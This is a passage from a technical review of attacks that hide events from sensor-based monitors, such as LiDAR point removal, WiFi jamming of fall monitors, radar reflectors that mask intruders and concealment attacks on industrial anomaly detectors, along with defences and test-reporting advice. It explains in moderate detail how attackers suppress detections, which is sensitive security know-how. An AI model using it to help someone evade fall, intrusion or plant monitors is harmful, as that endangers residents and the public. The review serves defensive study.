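*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) extended the vote to point clouds and proved the deletion rule given above. The tests used computer models of 40 kinds of object, each model with 2,048 points, and every vote used 16 random points. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of objects that the system labelled correctly and whose label no deletion of a given size could change.

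| Points deleted | Share of the object | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4% | 73.4% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 64.3% |
| 150 | 7.3% | 53.5% |

LiDAR removal attacks delete far more than this, often over 90% of an object's points. The certificate doesn't cover such large losses because the program samples only 10,000 of the possible groups. Even if all 10,000 give the right label, roughly 0.13% of all groups might still give a wrong one undetected. An attacker who deletes half of the points leaves only about 0.0014% of the groups intact, and all of those could be among the undetected 0.13%. With these settings, a unanimous vote guarantees the label against the loss of at most about 630 points, or 31% of the object.

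The limit is much lower for high-frequency LiDAR jamming, which moves many points instead of deleting them, because each moved point both removes good evidence and adds bad evidence. Under PointGuard's rule for changed points, even a unanimous vote guarantees the classification only when no more than about 86 of the 2,048 points are changed.

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) avoids sampling, so its guarantee has no probability of error. It assigns each point to one of 400 groups based on the point's coordinates, and each group gets one vote. Deleting a point can affect only one group, so if the correct label leads the runner-up by M votes, it takes more than M/2 deletions to overturn the result. The guarantee can never cover more than 200 deletions, or 2% of the 10,000 points in each test object. In a test where the attacker could add, delete or move up to 50 points, certified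 accuracy was 79%. Zhang and colleagues also ran this test on PointGuard, with its settings adjusted so that the two methods did about equally well without an attack, and its certified accuracy was 0%.

A classifier may well keep working beyond the point where its guarantee ends. Both point-cloud studies found that classifiers withstood the known deletion attacks better than attacks that add or move points, and both concluded that the deletion attacks were weak. Deletion may also just do less harm to a detailed shape, because a chair with half its points missing still looks like a chair. It could do more harm to a classifier that detects falls, because a few readings may hold all the evidence of a fall.

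The tests also gave the classifier one object at a time. A car's detector first has to find the object in a whole scene, and a guarantee about a pedestrian's label is of little use if the detector misses the pedestrian.

### Training on jammed recordings

The most direct evidence for WiFi comes from Liu and colleagues, who added jammed recordings to the training data of the four systems they had attacked. This is a simple form of adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from examples of the attack. The table compares the results with the lowest accuracy that random jamming with a network card caused before retraining.

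| System | Accuracy from guessing | Jammed, before retraining | Jammed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiFall | 25.0% | 26.2% | 65.0% |
| STFT | 16.7% | 15.7% | 68.8% |
| SignFi | 10.0% | 10.6% | 75.0% |
| WiLSTM | 16.7% | 44.7% | 62.5% |

Jamming had reduced three of these systems to guessing, so the jammed recordings must have contained information that the original classifiers could not use. This supports the view that much of the damage from random jamming comes from unfamiliar data rather than a complete loss of information. It also means that some of the highest success rates in the original attack reflect how developers trained their classifiers, which they can change.

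The improvement is real, but its measured size is probably imprecise. Allowing for rounding, all four figures are multiples of 1.25%, as they would be if each test had used 80 recordings. Liu and colleagues don't report how many recordings they used. They also don't say whether they tested the retrained classifiers on random gaps, targeted masks or both, so the columns may show results for different attacks.

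The defence may last longer against random gaps than against targeted masks. Random gaps do not depend on the classifier, so an attacker who uses them has nothing to update. An attacker whose masks target the classifier could respond by retraining the surrogate on jammed recordings too and searching for new masks. Liu and colleagues report no such test. They suggest alternating between searching for masks and retraining the classifier, so that both improve. This resembles the game that Globerson and Roweis solved for linear classifiers.

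Retraining also made the systems less accurate on normal recordings. For STFT, accuracy fell from 99.7% to about 87%. A home monitor processes normal movements all day and might never be jammed, so its users would constantly get less accurate results for a defence they might not need. The retrained systems also still mislabelled between a quarter and three-eighths of jammed recordings.

### Recovering echoes that the sensor throws away

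With LiDAR, the missing measurement may still exist inside the sensor, because the receiver records a full waveform for each direction and a processor then keeps only one peak. Yoshida and colleagues built a neural network, PULSAR-Net, that removes the attacker's pulses from the full waveform and looks for the peak again.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 12 metres away. Light takes 80 nanoseconds to get there and back, so the waveform has a small peak at that time. If the attacker's stronger pulses arrive at 130 and 230 nanoseconds, the processor picks one of those and reports a point at about 20 or 35 metres. The pedestrian's peak is still in the waveform but is missing from the point cloud.

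To find the right peak, the software must identify the false pulses. Many LiDARs fire several lasers at once, and the attacker cannot target just one receiver. A neighbouring receiver would therefore also record pulses at 130 and 230 nanoseconds, but its own echo might arrive at 300 nanoseconds, from a wall 45 metres away. Pulses that appear at the same moment in every waveform are probably the attacker's.

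An obvious method is to average the waveforms and subtract the average from each one. It works poorly because it leaves remnants of the attack and also weakens genuine echoes, particularly where several lasers hit the same surface. PULSAR-Net instead labels each moment of each waveform as background, genuine echo or attack. If A is the recorded waveform and M is a mask with ones at the attack pulses, the cleaned waveform is

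 = A ∘ (1 − M)

and its highest peak gives the new point. The defence is thus a removal mask as well, aimed at the attacker's pulses. The network compares waveforms across horizontal direction, vertical direction and time. Without these long-range comparisons, its share of correctly recovered points fell from 86% to 68% in one test.

Nobody has a large dataset of waveforms from jammed LiDARs, so Yoshida and colleagues made one. They took ordinary point clouds from KITTI and nuScenes, turned each point back into a pulse, and added simulated attack pulses across the 90 degrees in front of the car. For each of the two datasets, they trained on 1,000 scenes and tested on 100.

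On this synthetic data, PULSAR-Net put 83% to 87% of the nuScenes points and 89% to 90% of the KITTI points within 0.5 metres of their true distance when at least four lasers fired together. Without a defence, about 3% of points were that close. With only one laser at a time, the network recovered 68% of points on nuScenes, but detectors that used its output scored below 1 out of 100, evidently because the other third of the points were noise.

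The next table shows mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over types of object. The simulated results are for 25 simultaneous lasers.

| Test | Detector | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, PULSAR-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, nuScenes | PointPillars | 69.9 | 0.0 | 64.0 |
| Simulated, nuScenes | CenterPoint | 72.7 | 0.0 | 59.1 |
| Simulated, KITTI | PointPillars | 57.5 | 0.0 | 48.3 |
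| Simulated, KITTI | PV-RCNN | 74.8 | 0.0 | 56.1 |
| Real, stationary | PointPillars | 49.7 | 0.1 | 49.8 |
| Real, stationary | CenterPoint | 67.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Real, stationary | PV-RCNN | 44.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 |
| Real, driving | PointPillars | Not measured | 0.7 | 50.7 |
| Real, driving | CenterPoint | Not measured | 0.2 | 63.1 |
| Real, driving | PV-RCNN | Not measured | 0.0 | 53.8 |

For the real-world tests, Yoshida and colleagues worked with a manufacturer on a LiDAR that outputs its waveforms, then jammed it. They had trained the network only on synthetic data and did not adjust it for the new sensor. With the best detector, the network recovered 92% of the vehicles that the attack had erased when the LiDAR was stationary, and 73% in the driving scenes, at speeds up to 30.5 km/h.

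These results are impressive, but the evidence from real recordings is still thin. All the training data and 0.5-metre results are synthetic. The real tests cover 700 frames from what appear to be seven sequences, and neighbouring frames in a sequence look much alike. The tests measured only vehicles, so they are weak evidence about pedestrians. The driving scenes have no recording without an attack, so it is impossible to tell how much of the lower recovery rate is due to movement. Yoshida and colleagues also haven't analysed how often the network adds nonexistent objects to the driving scenes, although such errors do lower the scores in the table.

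The simulation may also favour the defence. Yoshida and colleagues scaled the genuine echoes so that the attack nearly always succeeded but the echoes stayed visible in the waveform. They acknowledge that a different scaling would have hidden the echoes completely. An attack that left no visible echo would defeat this method, however good the network.

The network could not simply be added to cars already on the road, because manufacturers would first have to give outside software access to the LiDAR's waveform. It also needs a LiDAR that fires several lasers at a time. That requirement is easier to meet, since Yoshida and colleagues list three commercial models that fire 8, 16 and 32 at a time. They intend the network to run only after a separate detector has reported an attack.

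WiFi jamming leaves nothing comparable to recover, because the transmitter never sent the missing packets.

### Keeping the signal from disappearing

Liu and colleagues suggest shielding the room with metal in the walls or special paint, so that the jamming signal is too weak to make the transmitter wait. This addresses the cause of the missing data without changing the classifier, but it is expensive and also blocks wanted WiFi signals. A nursing home that shielded its rooms might need extra access points to restore normal service. Shielding doesn't help against a jammer inside the room or protect LiDAR, which has to let in light of the same wavelength as the attacker's laser.

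A second sensor helps only if the same attack doesn't disable it as well. Let c be the chance that one attack disables both sensors together, and let a and b be the chances that each fails separately otherwise. The chance of losing both is then

c + (1 − c) · a · b.

If two sensors each have a 10% chance of failing independently, the chance that both fail is 1%. Adding a 5% chance of a shared cause that disables both raises this to about 6%, and making either sensor more reliable on its own barely lowers it. The chance of a shared failure is very high for two WiFi receivers on one channel, but should be low for a WiFi system and a pressure mat with its own cable.

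A wearable motion sensor that reports over the jammed channel can store its reading of a fall and send it when the channel is free, so a short burst of jamming only delays the alarm. Continuous jamming could delay it indefinitely. WiFi sensing uses the packets themselves to make the measurement, so when jamming blocks a packet, there is no reading to store.

How the software combines the sensors matters as much as the choice of sensors. In tests by Cao and colleagues, systems with a working camera still missed nearly all pedestrians when the LiDAR points disappeared, partly because some of the software required both sensors to agree. If each sensor falsely reports an obstacle in 1% of scenes, independently of the other, a car that brakes only when both agree would have a false alarm in 0.01% of scenes, while one that brakes for either would have one in about 2%. Requiring agreement reduces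 false braking, but it means an attacker needs to blind only one sensor.

### When nothing distinguishes the events

Globerson and Roweis had to limit the number of deletions because an opponent who could delete every feature would leave the classifier with no information. Far fewer deletions can cause the same problem. In the previous section's example, losing three readings made a fall and a harmless movement look identical, so no classifier could tell them apart.

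Usually the overlap is only partial. Let s stand for the data that survives, and measure the difference between falls and other movements by

D = ½ · Σₛ |P(s | fall) − P(s | other)|.

D is 0 if the surviving data has the same distribution in both cases, and 1 if the two never overlap. For any classifier,

P(reports fall | fall) − P(reports fall | other) ≤ D.

For example, suppose jamming removes the impact from 70% of falls, making those falls look exactly like someone sitting down. The other 30% still show an impact, which sitting down never produces. D is then 0.3. A monitor can detect 30% of falls with no false alarms, or all of them by also reporting a fall every time someone sits down. Better training can move the monitor between these two extremes, but cannot raise its detection rate more than 30 percentage points above its false-alarm rate.

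Liu and colleagues hope that more advanced adversarial training will produce a classifier that recognises both jammed and normal recordings accurately. Their results show room for improvement when the gaps are random and some of the movement remains in the recording. A mask that reliably removes the impact would bring D close to zero, and the classifier would have nothing to learn from.

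## What missed alarms mean for safety monitoring

When jamming removes the only evidence of a fall, no classifier can detect the fall, but the monitor's designers still decide how it responds to the missing signal. It can report "no fall", report that it has no data, or call someone. The choice matters because a missed alarm, a monitor's failure to report an event that took place, usually looks the same as a day when nothing happened.

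### Why silence passes for safety

A fall monitor normally outputs "no fall", so a broken one can appear to be working, whereas a speech recogniser's user notices within seconds if it stops. Suppose a monitor checks 43,200 two-second windows a day for a resident who falls twice a year. Only two of the almost 15.8 million windows in a year would contain a fall, so a monitor that always outputs "no fall" would be right more than 99.9999% of the time.

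Nobody would notice the failure until the monitor missed the next fall, on average six months later.

Developers are also more likely to hear about false alarms than missed falls. After a false alarm, someone comes to the room, finds nothing wrong, and may complain. A missed fall leaves no entry in the monitor's log, and whoever finds the resident on the floor an hour later may not think to check the log. A developer who adjusts the alarm threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to make the monitor less sensitive, unless someone is also counting the missed falls.

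Lost data makes the problem of missed alarms worse when a monitor can report only "fall" or "no fall", because it has no way to report that it cannot tell. Some WiFi systems fill gaps in the data with a straight line before the classifier runs, which turns "cannot tell" into "nothing happened".

### Products, standards and proposals

The clearest commercial use of WiFi sensing is home security. Kortz and colleagues mention home security products already on sale, but don't say whether anyone sells WiFi systems for detecting falls or children left in cars. Other kinds of sensor are more established. Airports, for instance, screen passengers with millimetre-wave scanners like those that Dorje and colleagues studied.

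WiFi sensing is likely to spread because the IEEE, the engineering association behind the WiFi standards, has a standard, 802.11bf, that makes sensing a built-in function of the network. *ZK-SenseLM* (Akgul, Eplik and colleagues, 2025) describes it as setting out the basic operations and reference designs for WiFi sensing. Standardised measurements make it easier to build a fall monitor on ordinary routers, but they do not show whether the monitor's classifier recognises falls or what the monitor does when packets go missing.

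Sensing with mobile networks is at an earlier stage. According to Kortz and colleagues, 3GPP, the body that writes the cellular standards, has studied 32 uses of sensing, including collision avoidance for drones and factory robots. Companies and researchers have begun field tests in China, the European Union and the United States. A missed detection in some of these uses could injure someone, so it would be ideal to decide how to handle missing data before the products arrive.

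### Hiding an intruder from a radar

Burglar alarms are the clearest example of a monitor that someone wants to silence. *RIStealth*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues, attacked WiFi-based intrusion detection with a programmable reflecting surface. In *Demo*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) used a similar surface to disrupt the radio sensing of passengers inside cars.

In *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection*, Akinwale, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on a millimetre-wave radar used to detect intruders. The intruder carries passive reflectors, which raise the readings around the intruder's echo. As with jamming, this raises the radar's detection threshold, so the intruder no longer stands out, but the reflectors transmit nothing.

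The table shows the share of radar frames in which the system detected no moving object at all.

| Intruder | Place | Frames with no detection |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, no reflectors | Outdoors | 0% |
| Robot | Outdoors | 44.2% |
| Robot | Corridor | 34% |
| Person | Outdoors | 14.8% |
| Person, with the body's own reflection reduced | Outdoors | 39.3% |

A person was harder to hide than a robot because a body reflects more strongly and its parts move at different speeds.

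A missed frame is much less serious than a missed alarm. The robot took about 17 seconds to cover 5 metres and the radar recorded 40 frames a second, so even with the reflectors, the system detected something in about 370 of roughly 670 frames for the robot, and in about 230 of 270 for the person. An alarm that sounds after any single detection would almost certainly have caught both. An alarm that requires detections in 80% of the frames over a few seconds, perhaps to avoid false alarms, might well have missed the robot. Akinwale and colleagues report the average share of hidden frames but not how long each hidden stretch lasted, so the number of missed alarms is unknown.

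The attack also depended heavily on how finely the radar measured distance and speed. Of the 15 combinations of these two settings the researchers tested, only four let the robot hide in more than 30% of frames, and in two they found no arrangement of reflectors that worked. They could not find a simple rule for predicting which combinations are safe, and they recommend testing each one before use.

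Setting the threshold from the median of the neighbouring readings instead of their average nearly eliminated the effect. As in the earlier radar example, suppose the threshold is five times the average, the intruder's echo measures 20, and eight neighbours all read 2. The threshold is 10, so the radar detects the intruder. If reflectors raise three of the neighbours to 30, the average rises to 12.5 and the threshold to 62.5, so the radar misses the intruder. The median is still 2, so a radar that uses it keeps its threshold of 10 and detects the intruder. Akinwale and colleagues caution that a more elaborate set of reflectors might affect enough neighbours to change the median too.

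This radar uses a fixed rule instead of a learned classifier, so the experiment is not direct evidence about sensing classifiers. Akinwale and colleagues suggest deep learning as a possible defence, because the intruder remains easy to see in the radar's raw map of distances and speeds. They did not test this defence, and learned radar detectors have their own weaknesses, as the earlier attack with objects attached to a vehicle showed.

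### What industrial monitors do differently

A factory or waterworks has many sensors that measure parts of one process, so a monitor can check them against each other. If a tank gains 5 litres a minute through one pipe and loses 3 through another, its level should rise by 2 litres a minute. If an attacker makes the level sensor report a constant 100 litres, the monitor calculates that the tank should hold 102 after one minute and 104 after two, and the growing difference reveals the attack.

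Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues studied a learned version of this check in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019). Their neural network predicts the next readings from flow and water-level sensors, pumps and valves in a water treatment plant, and the monitor raises an alarm when the predictions are too far off for too long. They left out the plant's chemical sensors because their normal readings had drifted too much between training and testing. They found that reporting a frozen water level still set off the alarm, because it did not fit the plant's other readings.

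The researchers then gave an attacker full knowledge of the network and an accurate model of the plant. The attacker could replace some sensors' readings in data recorded during real attacks on the plant. The table shows how many sensors or control devices the attacker had to alter.

| What the monitor checks | Attacks it detected | Attacks then hidden | Average number altered |
|---|---|---|---|
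| 12 sensors | 24 of 34 | 23 | 2.87 |
| 26 sensors and control devices | 29 of 34 | 27 | 3.74 |

Replaying old, normal readings was much less effective. On the larger system it required control of 10.26 sensors and devices on average, because the replayed values often didn't match the genuine ones around them. The optimised attacks partly depended on the exact network. When the researchers trained a new network, 18 of the 23 hidden attacks on the smaller system stayed hidden, as did 15 of the 27 on the larger one.

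*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in water distribution. Altering 4 of 82 sensors reduced a detector's recall, the share of attack activity it flags, from 68% to 12%. Replay made the detector raise more alarms unless the attacker controlled about 95% of the readings. Erba and colleagues tested their attacks both on recorded data and in real time on a physical test system.

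Both groups assumed an attacker who can replace readings with carefully chosen false values, whereas a jammer can only make readings disappear. The small number of sensors altered therefore doesn't mean that jamming three sensors would hide an attack on a waterworks. A plant that expects a reading from each sensor every second could notice the missing ones immediately.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) examines another limited attack, in which the attacker shifts the timing of malicious network traffic without changing its contents. Industrial monitors often group traffic into short time windows, so a small shift can move packets into a different window. These shifts weakened detection for traffic with enough packets but had almost no effect on other kinds. An attacker who could repeatedly query the detector was more successful.

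A home with one WiFi link has no second measurement to check against the first. Even in large sensor networks, checking measurements against each other helps less as the attacker controls more sensors. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) modelled pedestrian counters in Melbourne and used the fact that people who enter a junction must also leave it. With this constraint, the worst error an undetected attacker could cause fell by 54% when the attacker controlled one counter, but by only 19% when the attacker controlled a third of them.

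### Is it easier to fake absence or presence?

An attacker can fool a monitor by hiding a real event or faking one. Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that hiding an event may be easier in some systems. Their paper is about how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

Two of their more speculative proposals depend on detecting an attack automatically. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. "Automatic degradation" would lock or destroy important American assets if a system detected that the United States had struck first. An enemy would have to hide a real attack from a shield to keep it locked, or fake an American first strike to trigger the degradation.

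In a footnote, Patell and Guest argue that hiding a signal often requires only jamming, while faking one may require forging a message that passes an authentication check. But they add that with physical sensors, such as radar and seismic detectors, causing a false detection may be easier than completely suppressing a real one. They support these claims with reasoning, not experiments.

Random timing and pulse fingerprints work as a weak form of authentication for LiDAR. They prevented attackers from adding false objects of a chosen shape, but usually did not prevent them from removing genuine points.

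Akinwale and colleagues note that attackers who retransmit altered copies of a radar's signal can create fake objects but generally fail to hide real ones. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) reports that passive surfaces can create fake objects or suppress reflections from real ones, without transmitting anything.

The risk of missed alarms is less clear for WiFi sensing. Random jamming takes less preparation than faking a movement with a reflecting panel, but a classifier whose accuracy has fallen to chance may raise false alarms instead of raising no alarm. Nobody has shown that random jamming reliably produces the label "no event".

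With several sensors, whether it is easier to fake an event or hide one also depends on the alarm rule. If an alarm requires detections from k of n sensors, an attacker has to fake k detections to cause a false alarm and suppress n − k + 1 to hide an event that all of them would have detected. With ten sensors and an alarm after any single detection, faking requires one sensor and hiding requires all ten. If all ten must agree, faking requires ten and hiding requires one. If the rule requires six of ten, the two are about equally hard, since faking requires six and hiding requires five.

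### Continue, abstain or raise an alarm

A monitor that detects a gap can respond in three ways. It can fill the gap and report a label as usual, abstain by reporting that it has no reliable label for that period, or treat the gap as an alarm and send someone to check.

An example with invented numbers shows when each response makes sense. Suppose a missed fall counts as a loss of 10,000 units, a visit to the room as a loss of 20, and a notice on a carer's screen as a loss of 1. A visit always finds a fallen resident in time, but a notice leads to timely help for only 30% of falls. The resident falls twice in a year, and an attacker hides both falls in gaps in the sensor data. Let N be the number of gaps that year long enough to hide a fall, including those two.

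- Continuing costs 2 × 10,000 = 20,000.
- Abstaining costs N + 0.7 × 20,000 = N + 14,000.
- Raising an alarm costs 20 × N.

| Gaps in the year | Continue | Abstain | Alarm | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (about two a week) | 20,000 | 14,100 | 2,000 | Alarm |
| 1,000 (about three a day) | 20,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | Abstain |
| 10,000 (about 27 a day) | 20,000 | 24,000 | 200,000 | Continue |

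Raising an alarm is the best response to a gap when there are up to about two a day, and abstaining is best between two and about 16 a day. Above 16, harmless gaps are so common that reacting to them does more harm than missing falls. A reliable connection therefore also improves security, because it makes gaps rare enough to investigate. In the WiFi networks described earlier, more than half of normal recordings contained gaps, which is far too many to investigate unless the monitor ignores short ones.

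The table assumes an attack. Without an attacker, 100 two-second gaps cover only 200 seconds of the year and would almost never coincide with a fall, although bodies that block the signal make an overlap somewhat more likely. At 100 gaps a year, the cheapest response is to continue if the chance of an attack is below about 2%, to abstain if it is between 2% and 14%, and to raise an alarm if it is higher. Most homes are presumably in the lowest range, but a bank vault may not be.

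An attacker can also exploit alarms by setting off false ones. Suppose someone jams a care home's monitor 30 times a night for two weeks while nothing is happening. The 420 visits cost 8,400 units, and the staff learn that these alarms mean nothing. If they then respond in time to only one alarm in five, the next fall hidden by jamming has an 80% chance of going unnoticed. The attacker has caused this alarm fatigue without fooling the classifier. A burglar could do the same to a homeowner, who may switch the system off after a few evenings of false alarms. Kortz and colleagues point out that spoofed movement can also set off false alarms in intrusion detection, so the burglar doesn't need to jam the signal.

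Cheaper checks help with both problems. The monitor could first ask the resident aloud whether they are all right and send someone only if they don't give a reassuring answer. If the question costs 1 unit, a visit costs 20, and the question resolves 95% of harmless gaps, each harmless gap costs 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units on average. A thousand harmless gaps then cost about 2,000 units instead of 20,000, and staff make far fewer unnecessary visits. A fallen resident who can't answer still gets a visit. However, being questioned three times a day would annoy many people, and an attacker could increase that to 30 times a day.

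Letting a system abstain can hide a complete failure to detect rare events. ZK-SenseLM, the WiFi sensing system that Akgul and colleagues propose, withholds its decision when its confidence is low. It balances coverage, the share of cases in which it decides, against risk, its error rate in those cases. It also records the chosen balance in a form that others can verify, so an operator can't secretly change it. But coverage and risk are averages. A fall monitor that abstained during every fall and was right about everything else would have no errors and a coverage above 99.9999%.

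All of these responses require the monitor to detect that data is missing. A WiFi receiver can count the packets that failed to arrive, but a LiDAR sensor may return no points from one direction because the road there is open. A car can't brake every time this happens, so treating missing LiDAR points as an alarm makes sense only if the sensor can report that something interfered with its measurement.

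### What a test report should state

A buyer cannot judge a monitor from its average accuracy. A useful test report would state:

- the share of real events that the monitor missed, counted by event instead of by frame, with falls or intrusions listed separately from other activities
- the number of false alarms per day at the same settings, with competing monitors compared at equal false-alarm rates, as Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues did for their detectors
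- how much data normally goes missing where people will use the monitor, and how often a gap is long enough to hide an event
- whether the monitor continues, abstains or raises an alarm during a gap, how quickly it does so, and how often it abstained during real events
- how many sensors the test attacker controlled, and whether the attacker could remove readings, change their timing or rewrite them
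- what the attacker knew about the monitor, and whether the attacker adapted to its defences
- whether the tests used people and rooms that the developers had not used in training

The report should also explain how the developers chose the alarm threshold. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from scores recorded during a period without attacks. With 999 scores and a target of at most 1% false alarms, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. The 1% limit is guaranteed only if later conditions resemble the calibration period, so their system keeps adjusting the threshold as pedestrian traffic changes with the seasons. The guarantee also fails if an attacker was already active during calibration.

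Finally, a low miss rate means little without the number of events tested. If a monitor detects all 50 falls in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 6%, because a monitor that misses 5.8% of falls has a 5% chance of detecting 50 in a row. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of falls, testers would need 299 falls without a miss. To show the same for a monitor under jamming, they would need to jam the signal during all 299 falls.
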